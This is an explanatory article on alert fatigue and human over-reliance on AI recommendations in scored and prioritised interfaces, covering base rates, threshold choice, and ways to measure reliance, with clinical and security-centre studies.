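# Alert Fatigue and Over-Reliance on AI Recommendations in Ranked and Prioritised Interfaces

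## What are alert fatigue and over-reliance on AI?

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention or care a person gives to alerts after receiving many, most of them unhelpful. Over-reliance on AI means acting on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, when checking for oneself would have led to a better decision. Both problems arise where AI software flags, scores or sorts items and a person decides which ones to open and what to do about them. Hospitals, security teams and recruiters work this way, and so do people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction).

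One person can experience both alert fatigue and over-reliance in a single shift. For example, an analyst in a security operations centre, the unit that watches an organisation's computers for break-ins, might get an alert about a login from an unfamiliar country. She has closed thirty like it since midnight, all caused by travelling colleagues, so she closes this one without opening it and misses a login made with a stolen password. Further down the queue is a record of a large file transfer to an outside address, made by the thief. The size and destination are on her screen, and either would normally make her question the transfer, but she passes the record because she assumes that anything the system hasn't flagged is safe.

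The analyst gave the system too little weight on the login, where it was right, and too much on the file transfer, where it was wrong. A manager who learns only of the login mistake and tells staff to trust the system more may well see more mistakes like the one with the file transfer.

### Defining the two failures

Researchers often define over-reliance by its outcome. In what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the traditional view, users over-rely when they follow incorrect AI advice and under-rely when they do not follow correct advice. This definition is easy to apply but somewhat harsh, because a reviewer who cannot check a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept an error without having done anything foolish. That is why it matters whether the person's own check would have done better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible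 AI* (2025) includes a similar condition in its main example, in which a programmer accepts AI-written code containing a security hole despite having the knowledge to act differently. The paper treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude. People may follow a system they do not much trust because it saves them time.

Automation bias is an older term from psychology for the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe two errors it causes. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The analyst made an omission error with the file transfer. If she had locked an innocent colleague's account because the system rated it malicious,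 without checking the travel calendar, that would have been a commission error. The stolen password fits neither description, because the system flagged it and she missed the alert. Romeo and Conti use "appropriate reliance" to mean using the automation when its information is accurate and disregarding it when it is not.

Alert fatigue is harder to define. In their research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) propose a formal test under which fatigue is present when at least one of three quantities exceeds what a site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. The undecided share is a doubtful sign on its own, because it would also rise at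 an understaffed centre whose analysts carefully read every alert they reach. The override rate (the share of alerts that people dismiss) also cannot by itself distinguish fatigue from sound judgement, because a good reviewer dismisses nearly all alerts when nearly all of them are false.

### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Compliance with a warning system means acting when it issues an alert, and reliance means holding back from action while it is silent. The terms come from *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which raised the distinction as a possibility. Meyer made it part of a conceptual analysis of warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as switching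 quickly from the current task to the alarm, and a reliant operator as continuing with other tasks, expecting the automation to report any problem.

Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than "over-reliance" in AI research, which also covers following a wrong flag. In Meyer's terms, a commission error comes from too much compliance and an omission error from too much reliance. Alert fatigue shows up as compliance that has fallen too low.

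Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler argue in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a rational user's compliance should depend only on the system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that need action, and reliance only on its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are harmless. Actual users may not separate the two so clearly.

It is rational to be somewhat less vigilant when a system raises no alarm. Douer and Meyer explain that a user with a reliable system should accept weaker evidence of trouble after an alarm and demand stronger evidence without one. The analyst could reasonably be less suspicious of the unflagged transfer than of a flagged one, but she made a mistake in letting the missing flag outweigh the evidence on her screen.

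### Four forms of interface

The interrupting alert, the oldest form, is a sound, a flashing light, or a window that covers the screen until someone clears it. It works by taking attention from something else. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes how an alarm's sound overrides concentration on a visual task and sends the operator looking for its source. It also reports that designers in many fields accept excessive false alarms to avoid missing a real event. Each false alarm then interrupts the operator and calls for a check, and dismissing it is the quickest way back to work.

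A scored or tiered list does not interrupt the reviewer. Each item has a number or a label such as "critical", "medium" or "low", and the reviewer decides how far down the list to go. A low score has some of the same effect as no alert. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's severity scores among the habits analysts adopt when they face a steady stream of poor alerts. Both habits leave gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

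A reordered worklist changes the order in which a reviewer sees cases. For example, radiology software might move a scan with a suspected brain bleed ahead of scans that arrived earlier. Filtering, by contrast, removes items before anyone sees them. If the reviewer doesn't finish the list, such as when a shift ends with two hundred cases unread, reordering also acts as a filter for that day. A case's position can also affect how much attention it gets from those who do read it, an effect known as position bias.

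AI agents use approval prompts to ask a person for permission before actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. Alert fatigue and over-reliance look alike to an observer here, because both lead the reviewer to click "approve". With ordinary alerts, a tired reviewer clicks "dismiss" instead, which goes against the system. The actions an agent takes without asking are equivalent to cases where an alert system raises no alert.

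### Why most alerts are false

An accurate system will still produce mostly false alerts if the events it looks for are rare enough. Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of failing to account for a condition's prevalence, or base rate.

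For a modern prevalence figure, Ndichu and colleagues cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of network alerts at the security centre of a US supercomputing institute. About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with true attacks. The centre's analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so on a day with 100,000 alerts, about ten would be associated with true attacks.

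Now add an AI filter with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the real cases, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly passes 1% of the harmless ones to the analyst. It passes 9 of the 10 real alerts. It also passes 1% of the 99,990 harmless alerts, which is about 1,000. The positive predictive value follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability:

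PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With these numbers, 9 of the 1,009 remaining alerts are real, or about 0.9%. Although the filter has removed 99% of the queue, the analyst still sees roughly 111 false alerts for each real one. At two minutes each, the remaining alerts would take almost 34 hours to check.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the sensitivity stays at 90%, there are about 100 false alerts and 9 real ones, and the positive predictive value rises to about 8%. Better sensitivity helps far less. A filter that caught all ten attacks at the original 1% false-positive rate would have a positive predictive value of about 1%. In a similar example, Axelsson assumed 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, and found that a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000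 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the share was about 2%. He believed security officers would learn to ignore every alarm if so few were real, even if they had time to investigate them all. This was a conjecture, and Axelsson noted that nobody had yet tested it experimentally in intrusion detection.

The 0.01% figure depends on Yang and colleagues' decision to count only successful break-ins as true attacks. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, and another 49% came from activity that correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate explanation. If a centre wanted to see every attempt, the prevalence would be far higher and most of the difficulty in the calculation would disappear. The data also come from only one centre, on an unusually open research network.

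The rarity of attacks makes the filter's flags unreliable, but it also makes the filter almost always right when it holds an alert back. In the example, the filter holds back about 98,991 alerts, of which one is real, so the negative predictive value is about 99.999%. An analyst who never looks at these alerts will almost never be wrong about them. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The high value is little evidence that the filter works well, because a filter that caught no attacks would still be right about 99.99% of the alerts it held back. The analyst's daily experience therefore gives her reason to doubt the flags and to trust their absence.

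### What moving the threshold does

Most such systems compute a score for each item and flag those above a threshold. Douer and Meyer explain the consequences with signal detection theory, a model of how people and machines distinguish signal from noise. Real cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold within the overlap flags some harmless items and misses some real ones. The distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations, measures how well the system can tell the groups apart, and moving the threshold does not change it.

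The 0.1% case above therefore required a better filter. Raising the threshold of the old filter, which had 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, gives a different result, shown in the table. The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Each row is a different threshold, from lowest to highest, and the counts are averages per 100,000 alerts.

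| False-positive rate | False alerts shown | Real alerts shown | Silent misses | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 31% |

The lowest threshold produces the conditions for alert fatigue. The highest gives the analyst a short list on which nearly a third of the alerts are real, but more than half of the attacks trigger no alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, point out that the system's designer usually chooses the threshold. They argue that more false alarms should lower compliance, so that people respond late or, in the extreme, ignore the alerts (the "cry wolf" effect). More misses should lower reliance, so that people go back to watching the raw data and their other work suffers somewhat.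 This second effect depends on people finding out about the misses, and an analyst may learn of an unflagged theft months later or never.

Where the threshold ought to lie depends on prevalence and on what each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer give the standard rule for a decision-maker working alone. The item at the threshold should be more likely to come from a real case than from a harmless one by this factor:

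((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

By this rule, the 1% row in the filter's table is right for an organisation that considers one missed attack as bad as about 1,500 wasted checks, and the 0.1% row is right for one that puts the figure near 100. People usually fill in the formula by counting only the few minutes someone spends checking a false alarm. If the false alarm also makes the analyst slower to open the next alert, it does more harm than that, and the best threshold is higher than the formula suggests.

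## How can fatigue and over-reliance be measured?

The override rate is the easiest measure of alert fatigue to collect, because the software logs every dismissal, but it is weak evidence by itself. Suppose two doctors each receive 200 alerts, of which 20 matter. Doctor A dismisses the 180 useless alerts and acts on the 20 that matter. Doctor B dismisses 162 useless alerts and 18 important ones. Both have an override rate of 90%, but Doctor B acted on 10% of the important alerts and 10% of the useless ones, about the same as if she had picked alerts at random.

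Researchers disagree about how to interpret override rates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, treats raised override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that an override does not necessarily indicate fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or badly timed, or the clinician may have a good reason to do something else. They want hospitals to track the reasons for overrides, response times, how many alerts each group of staff receives, and what happens to patients afterwards.

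### An alert that doctors mostly overrode

A trial in 15 primary care clinics shows how misleading the override rate can be. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert about patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart. It had orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked, and an optional request for a kidney specialist's advice. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it or choose a reason to override it.

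The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and postponed it 182 times (14.6%). The most common reasons for overriding it were plans to repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188) and discuss the matter with the patient (179). Together these account for nearly nine in ten overrides, and all are sensible for someone who has only just opened the chart. In typed comments, several doctors noted that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug in the past, and others that a specialist was managing the condition. One asked in capital letters for the removal of an alert that stopped her from starting a visit.

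Even so, blood pressure improved more among patients whose doctors saw the alert than among those whose doctors did not. The first group was also more likely to receive an order in line with the recommendation (49.9% against 34.6%). Samal and colleagues suggest that the alert influenced doctors who overrode it and later placed the order elsewhere in the software. In a log of overrides, those cases would count as failures.

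The stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, because a doctor had to click something to clear the screen. The figures don't show whether the 283 repeat measurements took place. Doctors could postpone an alert without giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues accept that some may have done so to avoid giving one.

Acceptance does not prove good care either. In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake. A patient discovered one of these orders when a visit summary listed a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken. A hospital judging the alert by its acceptance rate would have counted that order as a success.

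### Better measures of fatigue

One improvement on counting responses is chart review, in which clinicians read the patient's record and decide whether the alert was relevant and whether the doctor responded appropriately. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 medication alerts, 200 of which doctors had overridden. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. At least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were therefore irrelevant, so a low override rate at this hospital would have been no more reassuring than a high one. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the 7.3% is not an estimate for the whole system. Chart review is also slow, and knowing how the patient fared may bias reviewers' judgement of the original decision.

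Fatigue develops over time, so a single chart review does not capture it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) called the concept poorly defined and used health records to test two possible mechanisms: overload from the amount and complexity of work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Researchers can look for desensitisation by plotting how often doctors respond to an alert against how many times they have already seen it.

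Desensitisation would produce a falling line on that plot, but so could repeated warnings that the doctor has already assessed. A doctor who decides in March that a patient can safely take two drugs together will correctly dismiss the same warning in April and May. A fairer test uses only the first alert for each new patient and compares the doctor's early responses with her responses after she has seen the warning hundreds of times.

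Hospitals also count the alerts themselves, which measures exposure but not how people react. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* used the number of firings and the number of alerts per patient as proxies for fatigue. The researchers considered the number of firings a poor guide, partly because an alert that does not interrupt can fire again whenever the doctor moves around the chart, but they included it because organisations often use it to find troublesome alerts.

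The test that Ndichu and colleagues propose for security centres uses the three quantities described earlier: the uninvestigated rate (the share of alerts with no decision), the analyst's false-positive rate (the share of harmless alerts that she labels malicious) and her loss of accuracy over the shift. All three are often high when fatigue is severe. But the test has a serious gap, because an analyst who gave up reading and closed every alert as harmless would stay within all three limits. Her uninvestigated rate would be zero because closing an alert is a decision, and her false-positive rate would be zero because she would label nothing malicious.

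Her accuracy might even rise. In the earlier example, the filter passed the analyst 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. Suppose that early in the shift she catches eight of the nine and wrongly labels 20 of the 1,000 harmless alerts malicious, giving an accuracy of 97.9%. If she later closes every alert unread, her accuracy is 99.1%, which would look like an improvement on the test. A centre can avoid this by calculating accuracy on the real alerts separately. It then needs enough alerts with known answers, and supplying them is one purpose of planted test cases.

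### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which earlier described an AI filter's threshold, applies equally to the person who reads the alerts. Discrimination is how well she tells important alerts from useless ones. Response bias is how readily she acts on an alert of either kind. Both come from two rates: her hit rate H, the share of important alerts that she acts on, and her false-alarm rate F, the share of useless alerts that she acts on. With the same bell curves of equal width as before, the standard formulas are:

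d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The first formula gives discrimination, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The second gives response bias, and a higher c means more reluctance to act. Doctor B, who acted on 10% of each kind of alert, has a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.28. Doctor A made no mistakes, so her d′ is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adjusting perfect scores slightly before the calculation.

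The table shows two ways a third doctor's afternoon might go worse than her morning. She also receives 200 alerts in each session, 20 of them important.

| Session | Important alerts acted on (of 20) | Useless alerts acted on (of 180) | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 14 | 6 | 90% | 2.36 | 0.65 |
| Afternoon, more reluctant | 10 | 2 | 94% | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Afternoon, poorer discrimination | 10 | 17 | 86.5% | 1.31 | 0.66 |

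She misses ten important alerts in either afternoon, up from six in the morning. In the more reluctant afternoon, she can tell the alerts apart about as well as before but needs stronger evidence before she acts. Her manager might help by reminding her of the harm a missed case can do. In the poorer-discrimination afternoon, that reminder would help little, because most of the extra alerts she acted on would be useless. Her override rate also falls that afternoon, so a manager who watched only that rate would think she was paying more attention.

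A high c, which reflects reluctance to act on alerts, is appropriate under the threshold rule given earlier when few alerts are important and false alarms do serious harm. The estimates are also rough when important alerts are scarce. If a doctor acts on 10 of 20 important alerts, her true hit rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. A security analyst who gets nine real alerts in a day would need weeks of data for a useful estimate of her discrimination, and an average over weeks would hide a decline within each shift.

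### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone, but many studies don't establish this. The traditional view described earlier counts a wrong answer that matches wrong AI advice as over-reliance, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often they changed their answer to match it, two measures that don't depend on whether the AI was right.

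Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve the problem with a two-step procedure. The person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. They leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who keeps a shared answer might be relying on either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason. The remaining cases give two ratios:

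Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ all cases where she starts wrong and the AI is right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where she starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose a reviewer's initial answer is wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. In another 20 cases, her initial answer is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 8. Her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. By switching, she gains 30 correct answers and loses 12, for a net gain of 18.

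The AI improved her accuracy, but she gave up a right answer in 60% of the cases where it was wrong, which is severe over-reliance. An employer who looked only at accuracy would miss this. She would have done slightly better by following the AI every time, gaining 40 right answers and losing 20.

The two ratios need to be read together. On a task with two possible answers, relative AI reliance is a hit rate (how often a reviewer switches to the AI's advice when it is right), and one minus relative self-reliance is a false-alarm rate (how often they switch when the advice is wrong). The reviewer switched 75% of the time when the AI was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so d′ was only about 0.4.

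Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate on its full test, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful because participants switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1% of cases) as when it was right (29.6%). They seem to have stuck to their first answers with little regard to the quality of the advice.

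A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. This group switched in 38.9% of cases where the advice was right and 30.6% where it was wrong, so they did distinguish right advice from wrong to some extent. The rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts these measures to advice from language models and adds a combined score, the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The reviewer in the example would score 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 1.25. The score makes designs easy to rank, but it can be higher for people who rarely follow the AI's advice. Someone who follows 3% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 3, while someone who follows 90% and 45% scores 2.

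### How much people rely on AI, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They point out that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests people follow it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors in such studies find most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and call this over-reliance. The definition also treats every error alike, whether the AI was clearly less likely to be right than the person or about as likely.

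Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They compare it with the level that a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. They divide the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

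The reviewer in the example followed the AI in 42 of 60 disagreements, or 70%. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would have followed it in 40, or 67%, and gained 40 correct answers. Someone who followed it in the best possible 42 cases would have gained 38. The reviewer gained 18. She therefore lost 2 correct answers by following the AI slightly too often and 20 by following it in the wrong cases.

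She over-relies badly by Schemmer and colleagues' measure, but by Guo and colleagues' measure she relies on the AI about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Both descriptions fit the data, though the second is more useful for helping her. The AI was right in 30 of the 42 cases where she followed it, so if a warning made her follow it less often in right and wrong cases alike, she would lose more correct answers than she gained.

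Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis may exaggerate that loss because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows the answer to each question in the data. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

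All of these measures require a first answer from the person alone, and 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected one. In a ranked or prioritised interface, the reviewer normally sees the score or flag before she opens the case. Asking her to commit to an answer first changes the work and may make her more careful than usual. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and reported no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and think that conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable performance differed between the two groups. An employer could instead hide the AI's output on a random sample of cases and compare the results, though this would show over-reliance only for the staff as a group.

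### Eye tracking, decision time and list scores

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. It can separate a reviewer who never looked at a suspicious area from one who looked and misjudged it, as researchers have tried to do with radiologists reading mammograms. The two mistakes may need different remedies. But eye tracking does not record what the person understood, and a long look could mean careful study, confusion or a wandering mind.

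Decision time is easier to collect, since most software already stores it, but it is even harder to interpret. A doctor may dismiss an alert in one second because she has stopped reading alerts or because she recognises this one. A slow response doesn't necessarily mean she considered the alert carefully. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, found that people who did a set of tasks in several short sessions took longer over each task than people who did them in one sitting, but were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers suspect that the extra time came from reading on small phone screens.

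Scores for ranked lists measure the list itself. The most common is nDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain at position k. It gives credit for each important item among the first k, and the credit shrinks further down the list:

DCG@k = the sum, over positions i from 1 to k, of the item's importance ÷ log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible order

Suppose a list contains three equally important alerts and k is 5. nDCG@5 is 1 if they fill the top three places and about 0.62 if they are in places three to five. Ndichu and colleagues recommend setting k to the number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day and comparing the score with that of a plain sort by severity. With a much larger k, a ranking would get credit for alerts that nobody has time to open.

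A high nDCG score does not show that anyone used the list well. An analyst who opens all five alerts finds the same three important ones in either order, so the difference between 1 and 0.62 matters only if she pays less attention to lower places. The formula discounts lower places at a fixed rate, but nobody has measured whether her attention falls at that rate. The score also leaves out every alert ranked below k. If there are eight important alerts and five of them fill the top five places, nDCG@5 is 1 even if the analyst never reads the other three.

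### Do long experiments cause the over-reliance they find?

Most evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which people make one decision after another with an AI's help. Zhang and colleagues list studies with 20 to 50 decisions in a row and suggest that participants may get bored and start agreeing with the AI. If so, the experiments would exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI when they make decisions only occasionally.

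In one study, 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI prediction appeared above each biography. The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each block, so they could track over-reliance over time. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. Half of the conditions also included explanations of the AI's predictions.

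The results supported the first part of the objection. Using a statistical model, Zhang and colleagues estimated that people in the single session agreed with about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block and about 60% in the last. Their time per task fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. The results did not support the second part, since people with short sessions were no less over-reliant overall and were significantly more so in one of the two analyses. Over-reliance fell slightly over time only among those who had short sessions and no explanations, and the researchers advise caution about that result because the groups were small.

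The experiment does not establish what caused the rise. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been as tiresome as the long one. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is arranged. But boredom from a long series cannot explain why agreement with wrong predictions was already near 47% in the first block. Some of that agreement may not be over-reliance, because some participants might have misjudged those biographies without the AI. Zhang and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's predictions.

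In 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* still described how reliance develops over time as under-explored. It also questioned the experiments, because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies it covered were novices, often crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Experts may behave differently, since they have more knowledge to check the advice against and more to lose from a mistake.

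A long series of decisions is realistic for people who work through queues. A security analyst may handle more than 50 alerts before lunch. Laboratory studies differ more from her work in how often the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong in one of every five tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, and in one of every two in Schemmer and colleagues' study. If it were wrong only once in a hundred cases, a participant with 50 tasks would probably see no errors, and the researchers could not calculate that person's over-reliance.

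## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

People may stop responding to alerts because they have too much to process at once, repetition has dulled their reaction, they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, or their attention fades over a long shift. Two common definitions of alert fatigue assume different causes. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes van der Sijs, who described a mental state resulting from alerts "consuming too much time and mental energy". *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes another definition, in which a doctor responds less and less to one type of alert as she keeps seeing it. A hospital that accepted the first definition would try to send doctors fewer alerts at a time, while one that accepted the second might change how its alerts look.

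### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Overload means that people have more to process than their time or concentration allows, so they can no longer separate the useful alerts from the rest. Habituation, which some medical researchers call desensitisation, means that people react less to something as it keeps recurring. Reasoned discounting means that people judge a kind of alert to be rarely worth the time it takes. Vigilance decline means that people become more likely to miss rare events the longer they have been watching for them.

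| Explanation | When response should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | When many alerts or other demands arrive together | Fewer demands at one time, even if the alerts are no more accurate |
| Habituation | With each further exposure to the same alert, even one that is usually right | A new appearance, or a period without the alert |
| Reasoned discounting | As the person learns that the alert is rarely useful | More useful alerts, once she has noticed the change |
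| Vigilance decline | Late in a shift, whatever the quality of the alerts | Rest |

To separate habituation from discounting, a hospital could compare two alerts that doctors see equally often, one usually right and the other usually wrong. Habituation should weaken responses to both, discounting only to the one that is usually wrong. To test for overload, the hospital could show the same alert alone on some randomly chosen visits and among several others on the rest. Ordinary hospital records rarely allow such clean comparisons, because the most frequent alerts tend to be the least useful and busy days bring both more alerts and more work.

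### Overload or desensitisation?

Ancker and colleagues tested two of these explanations on the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records, from January 2010 to June 2013, included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for overdue vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

The results seemed to support overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, a relative difference equivalent to accepting 14% of reminders instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

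Ancker and colleagues tested whether repetition desensitises clinicians by tracking how often they accepted six newly introduced reminders. If repetition dulled their response, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only one reminder, a prompt to give flu vaccines to patients over 65, showed this pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared.

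The case for overload is also weaker than it looks. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that any one of them accepted fewer reminders on days when she received more. Visits per year is a poor measure of pressure, since a clinician who works two days a week may have few visits a year and still be rushed on both days. Ignoring reminders may also partly explain why some clinicians received more of them. If a reminder comes back until someone acts on it, a clinician who ignores reminders will see more of them, and more repeats. One result contradicts the overload account, because clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

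Repeated alerts can also lower an acceptance rate even when nobody's behaviour has changed. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that fired 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after. Staff clicked the alert's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, but clicks per firing fell from about 0.60 to 0.14, which could be mistaken for severe fatigue.

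Ancker and colleagues cite two studies that provide better evidence for overload. In a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, Baseman and colleagues found that each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Miller and colleagues had experts judge whether overrides of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner, were appropriate. The study found that inappropriate overrides were associated with only one factor, the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This result is more informative than a fall in acceptance because it concerns mistakes.

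### Thirty-six weeks of the same alert

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that doctors responded less often after repeated exposure to alerts. Over 36 weeks, the patient record system alerted 178 doctors when a patient might suit a clinical trial that was recruiting. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

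Ancker and colleagues describe the fall in the response rate as 2.7% a week, but Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade press report on the research, puts it at 2.7% every two weeks, from a starting rate of about 50%. The two-week period fits Embi and Leonard's result better. A rate that starts at 50% and loses 2.7% of its value every two weeks reaches about 31% after 36 weeks. With a weekly loss it would reach about 19%, far below what they found.

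Habituation may not explain the decline. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports 907 alerts, or about five per doctor over the 36 weeks. That is very little repetition, though the doctors may have received many other alerts. Health Data Management also reports that referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, a much steeper drop than in responses. If every referral followed a response, doctors who responded referred about two-thirds of those patients at the start and a quarter at the end. Doctors who had merely stopped noticing the alert would have responded less, but they would have had no obvious reason to refer fewer of the patients they did consider. Perhaps they had learned that few of their patients were suitable or wanted to join, or had already referred the easiest candidates.

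### How often do doctors override drug alerts?

Articles on alert fatigue often state that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. The range comes from a 2006 systematic review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, as both Ancker and colleagues' references and *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* indicate. The review covered 17 papers on various kinds of drug safety alerts. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, instead credit the range to Phansalkar and colleagues and apply it only to drug interaction warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* claims that override rates for interaction alerts now consistently exceed 90%.

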